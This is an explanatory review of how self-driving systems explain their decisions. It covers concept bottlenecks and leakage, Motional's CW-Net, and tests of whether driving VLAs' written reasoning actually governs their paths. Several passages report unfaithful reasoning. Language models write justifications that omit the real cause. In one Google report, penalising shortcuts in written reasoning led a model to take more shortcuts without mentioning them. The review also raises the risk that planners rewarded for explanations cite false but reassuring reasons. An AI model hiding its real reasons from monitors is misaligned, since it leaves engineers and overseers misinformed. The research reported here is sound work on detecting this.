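*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a clear example of leakage. The network must tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", but the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always absent, so they should be useless for the task. Their soft scores can still help predict the answer. For instance, a handwritten 9 might look a little more like a 4 than an 8 does, and the second part of the network can learn to use such differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also demonstrates leakage with data in which the true concepts carry no information about the answer.

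A score named "close to cyclist" might rise slightly on wet roads, and the planner might learn to slow down in response. The log would show a low cyclist score and a car that slowed, so an investigator would have no reason to suspect the wet road.

Hard bottlenecks showed almost no leakage in Alshami and colleagues' tests, but they were often much less accurate. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that even hard concepts may not eliminate leakage.

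Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name in advance every concept a task will require, so a model may need some leakage to be accurate. He calls leakage "benign" if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and he proposes training models for both. He accepts that leakage raises legitimate safety concerns, including that the model may exploit false correlations. He answers the complaint that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning by arguing that, when the concept list is incomplete, they can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a model without leakage either.

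Whether benign leakage is acceptable depends on who uses the explanation. It may suit a radiologist who wants an accurate grade and the ability to correct it. But a crash investigator needs a log of everything the decision depended on, and leakage makes that log incomplete even if the car drives well. Leakage is also hard to prevent in driving because no list of concepts can cover everything that matters on a road. *Driving the Wrong Way (2026)* avoids a predefined list by looking for concepts that an end-to-end driving model has already learned.

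A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on synthetic images that swapped one of a bird's usual attributes for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is below chance, although most had scored at least 95% for concept accuracy on ordinary photographs. They had apparently memorised which attributes go with each species. A driving model could base its "close to cyclist" score on the presence of a cycle lane and still do well on an ordinary test.

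### Motional's Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company, put a concept bottleneck into a real self-driving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The researchers added a concept layer to a planner that already worked rather than training a new one from scratch.

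The original planner compares candidate paths. An encoder summarises the scene and a candidate path as a list of numbers, *z*, and a reward layer turns *z* into a single score. The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net keeps the encoder but replaces the rest. A concept classifier *C* turns *z* into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer *R′* sees only those concept scores, and the car follows the path with the highest

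R′(C(z))

Kenny and colleagues froze the encoder's weights, so training could not change how it summarised a scene. They trained *C* and *R′* together to recognise the concepts and reproduce the original planner's driving. According to the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several concept labels.

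Suppose, for example, that there are only two concepts, and that *R′* for a path is 3 times its score for "keeping up with traffic" minus 5 times its score for "approaching stopped vehicle". The two candidate paths then score as follows.

| Path | Keeping up with traffic | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 0.8 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car stops because the reward for stopping, 0, is higher than the reward for driving on, −1. If an engineer changes the stopped-vehicle score from 0.8 to 0, the reward for driving on rises to 3 and the car continues. This shows that the planner stopped because of that score, but not why *C* gave a score of 0.8.

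Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of the original planner's, which supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy much. However, Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the CW-Net paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the team used an earlier experimental planner that was competitive but had "notable gaps". A concept layer might reduce performance more in a better planner.

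The concept scores were less impressive. In the preprint, the classifier detected 77% of the cases in which a concept was present (recall), but only 23% of the concepts it reported matched the labels (precision). For a rare concept, 23% can still be far better than guessing, though it is poor for a display that a driver is supposed to believe. The low precision also raises the possibility of leakage, because the planner drove almost as well as before while relying on scores that often didn't match the concepts they were named after.

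### Tests with a safety driver

The team tested CW-Net on a Motional vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov says the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The main evidence about the driver's understanding comes from three situations on the track, involving a traffic cone, a cyclist and parked cars.

In the first of these, the car repeatedly stopped near the cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov attributes this "hallucination" to the planner's training data and says the explanation helped the team resolve the problem.

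Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that gave good evidence against the driver's theory, but it did not by itself show that the display was right. To show that, an engineer would have to set the stopped-vehicle score to zero and check whether the planner drove on, as in the invented example. CW-Net makes this test easy to run, which is an advantage over a heat map.

The cyclist case was more dangerous. The car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably believed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations indicated that it had not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that the car stopped only because emergency braking took over when it got too close to the cyclist. After seeing the explanations, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

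MIT News attributes the failure to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". Tomov says that the vehicle did detect the cyclist but the experimental planner did not base its decisions on that information. Both agree that a separate safety system stopped the car. CW-Net does not explain that system, so although CW-Net's display could suggest that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, follow-up analysis was needed to establish what had applied the brakes.

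The parked-car case is weaker evidence for the design. According to a footnote in the preprint, the team used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the concept scores did not feed into the driving decision. Koh and colleagues warned about this side-branch arrangement. The explanation may still have helped the driver, but the architecture did not guarantee that it reflected how the planner reached its decision.

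The preprint's interviews covered only four safety drivers and one engineer. They were trained to watch for mistakes, so their reactions may be a poor guide to those of an ordinary owner who glances at a screen. The cases are best read as demonstrations that CW-Net can correct a professional's mistaken belief, not as an estimate of how often it would.

### The online studies

In an online test described in the preprint, Kenny and colleagues asked 120 people to consider the track situations and rate how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News reports that larger online studies used real situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and that explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

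The prediction result is the stronger of the two. People may stop agreeing with a belief because a display contradicts it, even if the display is inaccurate. A prediction can be checked against what the car does next, so better predictions are evidence of a better mental model. But predicting a car's behaviour from a computer at home is much easier than predicting it at the wheel in time to take over.

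### Whether the displayed concept causes the manoeuvre

Motional and MIT claim that CW-Net's explanations are not only helpful but "causally faithful", meaning that the concepts determine the driving. Tomov says, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". In the cyclist case, however, the safety system applied the brakes, so the claim can hold only for the planner, not for the car as a whole.

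Even there, the architecture guarantees less than the sentence implies. *R′* takes only the concept scores as input, so those scores together determine how it ranks the paths. But the concept with the highest score, which the display would show to a driver, did not necessarily determine the decision. The planner may have responded to small changes in several scores that looked close to zero.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Julie Shah of MIT is a senior author of both this paper and the CW-Net paper. The researchers applied the CW-Net design to a simulated aircraft following another and to a simple car-racing game. They replaced each concept's score with one from another situation where the concept was likewise present, or likewise absent, and measured how far the output moved. They then calculated the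 share of the total effect that came from present concepts. In a faithful model, absent concepts should contribute almost nothing.

In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, and the present concepts accounted for only 50.0% of the effect. In the racing game, one of three is present, and it accounted for 33.1%. These are about the shares that would result if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, even though CW-Net had recognised the concepts with at least 90% accuracy in both tasks. A bottleneck of Koh and colleagues' type had a similar problem with bird photographs, where the attributes a bird actually had accounted for 41.6% of the effect.

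Rountree and colleagues compared CW-Net with their own replacement, CCW-Net, but did not test Motional's planner. A planner with more concepts and far more training data might behave differently. Still, the results undermine the argument that the network's design guarantees faithful explanations. They also make it risky to treat a low cyclist score as proof that the cyclist did not affect a decision.

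CCW-Net does better on this measure. It changes the architecture so that an absent concept contributes little, and adds training terms that penalise any effect of absent concepts on the output. Present concepts then accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the aircraft task and 89.8% in the racing game. Accuracy barely fell in the aircraft task. In the racing game, CCW-Net's mean squared error in reproducing the expert's controls was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could complete the track. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, the share from present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in one set of runs, but concept accuracy barely changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

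Even a perfectly faithful version of CW-Net would explain only the planner, which works from a scene the perception system has already processed. If the perception system misclassifies a shadow as a stopped vehicle, CW-Net may correctly display "approaching stopped vehicle" as the reason for braking but leave the vision error unexplained.

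## Cars that state their reasons in words

A concept layer can report only the causes its engineers listed, while a driving system that writes sentences can also mention causes they didn't anticipate, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer's hand signal. This freedom makes the explanations harder to check, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost any decision.

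### From captions to reasoning traces

Early systems described driving after the fact. BDD-X, a dataset from 2018, paired driving videos with explanations of what each driver did and why, written by people who had watched the videos but had not driven the cars. In 2023 Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced LINGO-1, which commented on driving and answered questions about it. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, produced both the commentary and the car's path.

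Many newer driving VLAs write a reasoning trace before they produce the path. Developers borrowed the idea from language models, which often answer hard questions better after writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Because the trace comes first, it appears to lead to the path.

Research on language models gives reason to doubt that a car's stated reasons reflect how it made its decision. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the right answer was always A. Models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote justifications that did not mention the pattern. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) that later research found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too.

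### How Alpamayo produces its text and its path

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving VLAs, one of which Panda and colleagues tested by erasing objects from street scenes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original design. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short "chain of causation", such as a decision to slow down because of a speed bump. A smaller component, the action expert, refines random noise in ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures that determine the car's path for about the next six seconds.

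Let *x* be the images, motion and any instructions, *c* the reasoning and *a* the path. The model's probability of producing a particular text and path is

π(a, c | x) = π(c | x) × π(a | c, x)

The last term contains *x* as well as *c*. In a concept bottleneck, the decision depends only on the concept scores, but Alpamayo's action expert also receives what the larger model computed from the images and motion. It could therefore produce a good path without using the text.

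NVIDIA criticised older datasets for vague advice to be cautious and for irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. To avoid these faults in its own training text, it has human labellers pick from a fixed list of driving decisions and lets them cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Language models such as GPT-5 write most of the labels, following a similar scheme. But both the human and machine labellers also see what the driver did next, because they need this to identify the decision. The model therefore learns from an observer's account of why a human driver acted, which may differ from the driver's own reasons.

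According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet last updated in August 2026, the company renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1, and the model's successors are Alpamayo 1.5 and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super. The fact sheet describes all three as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", meaning that developers use them to train and evaluate smaller models for cars.

In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run on a car's own computer. It plans a path from camera images in 160–190 milliseconds, and it writes out its reasoning only when needed, to save computing time. If it treated an empty, sunny road as routine, it might leave no written explanation for phantom braking there.

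### What the text has to depend on

NVIDIA argues that these traces help developers "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation", and it uses them in its safety-validation process. A trace can support such a diagnosis only if the car's path depends on the text and the text depends on the scene.

Suppose a car brakes on an empty road after its model writes that it is slowing for a stopped vehicle. If the path doesn't depend on the text, an engineer could stop the model from describing vehicles that aren't there, and the car would still brake. If the text doesn't depend on the scene, perhaps because the model has learned that slowing usually goes with a vehicle ahead, the sentence doesn't help her find what the model got wrong in the image. As with CW-Net's display, a sentence about an imaginary vehicle can still be faithful if the model misread a shadow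 as a vehicle and braked because of it.

NVIDIA's best evidence that reasoning matters is that it improved planning. On difficult scenes, the company compared a model fine-tuned on paths alone with one fine-tuned on reasoning and paths. Each model proposed six paths per scene, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the best of them and the human driver's path. Adding reasoning reduced this distance from 0.994 to 0.868 metres.

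Foutter and colleagues distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. Learning to write about pedestrians could help a model represent them better and so plan better paths, even if the sentences it writes while driving have no effect on those paths. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small camera-only model, with 68 million parameters, that outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. The models differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of written reasoning.

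### Training with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning mattered by withholding it, and other information, during training. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from real driving recordings that Motional released. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample. Like NVIDIA's labellers, it had access to the path the human driver then took.

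The researchers then fine-tuned copies of a vision-language model with seven billion parameters on different versions of the data. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the recorded one. In the closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car while other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The table gives scores for plans covering three seconds.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collision rate |
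|---|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle state, navigation and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning, but no vehicle state or navigation | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the scores, but removing the vehicle-state and navigation inputs, which include the car's past positions, speed and goal, lowered the open-loop score by 38 points and the closed-loop score by 13. Song and colleagues conclude that the models plan by extrapolating from these inputs and that the reasoning is a by-product.

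The result for the model without images is alarming, but it also weakens the conclusion. If a model without images scores as well as one with them, the test rarely requires understanding the scene, so reasoning about the scene could hardly have improved the score, whether or not the model used it. A fairer test of the reasoning would focus on hazards that a car can't anticipate from its own motion.

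Comparing separately trained models also can't show whether any one of them uses its own text, so Song and colleagues changed the text directly. They took the model trained with everything, replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it continue and produce a path. The open-loop score for its plans fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's past path, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right, but kept the images unchanged. A model further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of showing examples to copy, still wrote correct reasoning for the scene, but its path contradicted that reasoning. For example, it might argue for a left turn while its path turned right. A manual check found such a contradiction in every sample tested. This is the study's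 best evidence that text and path can come from different inputs, because the text followed the images and the path followed the false history.

The researchers also measured how the model divided its attention among its inputs while producing the path. In its final layer, 27% went to the vehicle-state and navigation text, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. Kim and Canny's experiments on steering showed that attention doesn't establish influence, and 19% is not negligible, so the tests that changed the inputs are more informative.

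### Editing the reasoning of finished models

Song and colleagues trained most of their models themselves, so their results might not apply to VLAs that other teams had already released. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested four such models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited that text, fed it back and recorded how the path changed. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

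Some edits changed the meaning. The researchers negated the decision with a template, inserted a decision from another scene, or had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Other edits removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with filler of the same length.

A path might shift simply because the wording changed. As a control, the researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. For edit *T* in scene *s*, the effect is

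Δ(T, s) = D(path after edit T, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

where *D* is the average distance between two paths. An effect near zero means that changing the meaning moved the path no more than rewording it did.

To put the distances on a common scale, the researchers also blanked out each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from their average distances.

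| Model and dataset | Delete text | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

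Deleting the reasoning text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This may be because the models were trained with text present, in which case the larger effect of deletion doesn't show that they use the text's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5's results were closer to what we would expect if its stated reasons explained its driving. Deleting its reasoning had almost no effect, while all three changes of meaning moved the path noticeably. Unlike the version of Alpamayo 1 in the test, it had been trained with reinforcement learning, although the study can't show that this caused the difference.

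Even for Alpamayo 1.5, no change of meaning had more than about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between reasoning and behaviour weak. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison because it removes the road from view, whereas a path that correctly followed "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" might move by only a metre or so. In absolute terms, rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing did, and the end of the path by 2.1 metres more, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The measure also doesn't account for direction, so a path that moved left after the text changed to "right" would count as responsive.

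### Removing the object that the text mentions

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text depended on the scene by using an image editor to erase the object a model gave as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects named in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, 164 in Alpamayo 1's and 104 in AutoVLA's, then ran each model again.

The new reasoning consistently stopped citing the missing object. This is reassuring because it shows that the text responds to the images, but it doesn't show that the object had influenced the path. A model that simply captioned the most prominent object in view would also stop mentioning a truck once the truck was gone.

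The path did not always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. In the edited scene, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

The KAIST researchers also compared the direction stated in each model's unedited reasoning with the side on which its path ended. On DriveLM, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA. On PhysicalAI-AV, they matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo 1, both slightly worse than a coin toss. At the median, the end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA.

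This looks like damning evidence against Alpamayo, but the shape of the road could explain much of it. Alpamayo gives its paths relative to the direction the car is facing at the start. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that stays in its lane for a distance *d* ends up displaced sideways by roughly

d² / 2R

A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it would end about 4.6 metres to the right of its initial line of travel. If it also moved half a metre left within its lane to avoid a parked truck, as the text described, its path would still count as going right. Manalu and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

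Small nudges are also hard to judge from a car's end point. NVIDIA's labelling guide defines a nudge as a temporary move to gain clearance, and a nudge that crosses the lane line must end with a return to the original lane. Even on a straight road, a car that passed a truck and came back could finish to the left or right of its original line. The Alpamayo examples that Manalu and colleagues print are nudges. AutoVLA's 7-metre separation suggests that many of its stated lefts and rights were full turns, for which the end point is a much better guide.

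AutoVLA's good score may also overstate how much it relies on its text. The model receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left-hand path without either depending on the other.

The figure of 71 in 155 therefore doesn't show that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts itself half the time. A better test would measure how far the car moved from the centre of its lane while passing the obstacle. Another would be to change "left" to "right" in the same scene and check which way the path moved, since the road's curve would affect both paths alike. The edits already provide the necessary paths, but the published results give only distances.

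Changes of speed avoid the problem of curvature. When Foutter and colleagues inserted a cyclist into a road scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing down. The text and the planned path clearly didn't match, though a single example can't show how common such mismatches are.

### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues, including researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA, tried to train models to be more faithful. They first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed much the same or got worse, which suggested that better driving would not by itself produce better explanations.

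Their own planner writes a scene description *z₁*, a justification *z₂* and a short decision *z₃*, such as "yield", before producing the path *a*. In the ideal they describe, each step depends only on the one before:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

where *o* is what the car observes. Changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would then have to change the path, because the images could not influence it by any other route. Real driving VLAs have no such restriction, and Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train on direct tests of it.

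Instead, they check whether pairs of steps agree. The five checks compare the observation with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, and the path with both the decision and the justification. If R(u, v) is 1 when a pair is consistent and 0 when it isn't, the score for a whole output τ is

F(τ) = ∏ R(u, v)

so one inconsistency makes the score 0.

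Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, assuming that the checks never make mistakes. In a faithful chain, each step comes from the one before and should therefore agree with it. Steps further apart are linked through the steps between them, so they should agree too. Every check then gives 1, and so does the product. They also assume that a step which depends on the previous one makes sense in light of it. A model that always turned right after writing "left" would depend completely on its text and still fail the consistency check. This second assumption is reasonable for explanations meant for people, who would read "left" in the ordinary way.

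However, consistency isn't sufficient. A model could generate the text "slow down for the cyclist" and a braking path separately from the same image. The two would agree, but changing the text would not change the path.

The researchers trained a critic named Pinocchio to estimate *c*(u, v), the probability that a pair is consistent. They then used reinforcement learning to train the planner to maximise the average of

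−(path error) + Σ λ(u, v) log c(u, v)

where the weights λ set how much each check counts. They trained on American driving and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Average path error | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Language-model judge comparing the reasoning with a reference | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
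| Rewards for path accuracy and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio improved consistency by 18 percentage points over rewarding path accuracy alone and by 4 points over the language-model judge, but its path error was slightly larger. Its advantage over the judge came from making the path agree with the text, although the judge was better at making the descriptions fit the scene.

These gains partly reflect a better fit to one evaluator, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final planners. Gemini agreed with a majority of human annotators on 87–95% of judgments, depending on the check, so its grades are informative. But training could have taught the planner to exploit Gemini's mistakes.

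A test with invented hazards, including fires and wrong-way vehicles, produced weaker evidence. The Pinocchio-trained planner responded properly in both text and path in 7.6% of 66 scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The new planner's path was a proper response in 31.8% of scenes, regardless of its text, so when it avoided a hazard, its written reasoning usually did not properly account for the manoeuvre.

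### The risk of rewarding good explanations

Simple rules can also produce high consistency scores. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, used fixed rules to check whether a planner's stated hazards and intentions fitted its chosen action, and rewarded the planner when they did. It scored 97.2% for consistency on 574 test samples but chose the correct action in only 80.1%. For the training data, a larger model picked each action and then wrote a rationale for it, and the researchers moved the rationale in front of the action. The planner therefore learned to give its rationale first from examples that were written to justify an action already chosen.

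Rewarding a model for its stated reasons can also make those reasons less honest. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Something similar could happen in driving. Suppose a planner brakes because of a shadow. If it wrote "slowing for a shadow", a critic might mark it down for poor justification. It could score better by citing a real vehicle far ahead that had no effect on its path. That explanation would fit both the scene and the braking, and a passenger might find it more reassuring, but the engineer would not learn from it that the planner had braked for a shadow.

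None of these driving studies shows that this has happened. A reward for consistency also differs from Google's penalty, because the model can also earn it by changing its path. But the risk applies to models meant for cars. NVIDIA used AlpaJudge, a model that scores reasoning, to select training data and provide rewards while developing Alpamayo 2 Edge. A high AlpaJudge score is therefore weak evidence that Edge's reasoning is faithful. Developers could get stronger evidence by keeping the scene the same, editing the reasoning, and checking whether the path changes as the new text implies, as long as they don't also train the model on that test.

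## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

One way to test an explanation's accuracy is to edit the car's reasoning and check whether its path changes. An accurate explanation can still be useless, for instance if a safety driver needs five seconds to read it but has only two to react. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

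### Three levels of evaluation

Suppose a heat map highlights a shadow on the road as the reason a car braked. An *application-grounded* test would have the map's intended users work with it in their real job. A carmaker could give recorded phantom-braking events to two groups of engineers, provide heat maps to only one group, and count how many faults each group finds and fixes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest also measuring how much human-written explanations help with the same task. This kind of test takes weeks of specialists' time, and the result may not apply to another company's cars. But no other level of testing directly shows that the maps help engineers fix faults. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, likewise holds that only studies with medical professionals can establish whether an explanation is useful.

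A *human-grounded* test uses lay people and a simplified task. For example, volunteers could look at photographs of roads with heat maps and predict whether the car will brake. These tests are cheap. One study in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) cost $70 for 50 participants. A good result would show that people can learn something about the network from the maps, but not that the maps would help an engineer find a fault sooner.

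A *functionally-grounded* test involves no people. Software could erase the shadow, record how far the brake score falls, and repeat this for thousands of other images. This can show that the score depends on the highlighted pixels, but not that anyone understands the map. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate for kinds of explanation that studies with people have already validated. They also accept these tests when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

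### Automatic measures

Automatic measures of faithfulness rely on indirect signs because faithfulness has "no directly observable gold standard" (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). The *deletion* measure removes pixels in order of their heat-map scores, highest first, and reruns the network after each step. If the map is right, the network's output should fall quickly.

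In a hypothetical example, an image has four regions and a brake score of 0.9. Removing the shadow lowers the score to 0.1, and removing any other region has no effect. The table compares a map that ranks the shadow first with one that ranks it last.

| Map | Brake score after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 regions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow first | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Shadow last | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 |

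A lower average is better. With real images, software removes a small percentage of the pixels at a time and reports the area under the resulting curve. The *insertion* measure starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels back in the same order, so a higher average is better. In the example, the shadow-first map would get 0.74 and the other map 0.26.

Both measures have the same problem as occlusion. A road with a grey hole in it is unlike any image in the network's training data, so the brake score may fall just because the image looks strange. Deletion also favours any heat-map method whose own calculation uses the same filler, as Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Filling the holes with black, for example, would favour integrated gradients with a black baseline.

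Retraining the network after removing pixels addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. Researchers remove the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. They repeat this with more pixels removed each time. Because the new network is trained on images with holes, the holes should no longer reduce its accuracy simply by being unfamiliar. But since it is a different network, the test shows whether the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones lacked, not whether the original network used them. If either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, a new network can learn to use whichever line remains, so a map that correctly highlights the line the original network used will get a poor score. Retraining a large driving model at every step would also take a lot of computation.

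Pointing measures compare a heat map with a box a person has drawn around an object. In the *pointing game*, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. A stricter version divides the area that the map and the box share by the total area they cover. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that the network may use different features from the ones people expect. The same objection applies to comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines.

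These measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation. One way to choose between them is to test the measures. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for text explanations by editing language models so that one explanation in each pair is known to be more faithful. It then counts how often a measure gives that explanation the higher score.

### Predicting what the model will do

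*Forward simulation* tests whether a person understands a model by having them predict its output from an input and an explanation. A prediction is correct if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong. Someone who understands that a network brakes at shadows should predict braking on an empty, shadowed road, even though a good driver would keep going. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a bird-recognition study, therefore counts predictions of the model's choice separately from correct identifications of the bird. In the online tests of CW-Net, participants were also asked to predict what a car would do.

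An explanation can make this test too easy by giving away the answer. If a heat map turned red whenever the car was about to brake, people could predict the braking perfectly without learning why it happened. Colin and colleagues avoided this by showing explanations only while participants were learning and hiding them during the test. For people who had learned from *K* examples, they defined an explanation's utility as

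Utility = P(correct prediction after learning with explanations) / P(correct prediction after learning without them)

so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

The study recruited 1,150 people online for three scenarios. Each person studied 15 images in three sessions and, after each session, predicted the network's output for seven new images. Each group saw one of six kinds of heat map, no map, or a control map that highlighted eye-catching areas without reference to the network.

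In one scenario, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had learned with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Three of the six explanation methods helped significantly in this scenario. Three methods also helped when the network sorted leaves into two plant families, but Grad-CAM was not one of them. None of the six helped people predict the output of a network that often confused two species of fox.

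Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image affected the network's decision but not which features of those parts mattered. Highlighting both foxes' ears doesn't reveal whether the network responded to their shape or their size. Their data support this, since the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. An engineer investigating phantom braking could learn from a few maps that a car brakes at shadows, much as participants learned about the snow. As with the foxes, she would have more trouble working out why it brakes at some shadows and not at others.

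### Whether better scores mean more useful explanations

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's utility with its deletion score. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. The comparison covers only six methods in each scenario, so it is weak evidence that better deletion scores go with lower utility, but it does not support substituting deletion scores for testing with people.

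Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence score, and all but one group also saw a heat map or three similar training images. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, an automatic rule that accepted only high-confidence labels was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heat maps did better, at up to 88.8%.

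People who saw genuine explanations beat the automatic rule, but people who saw heat maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph, with no access to the network being explained, beat it by a similar margin. The maps may therefore have helped mainly by directing attention to the object. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart, every heat-map group did worse than the automatic rule. People who saw similar training images did slightly better than the rule.

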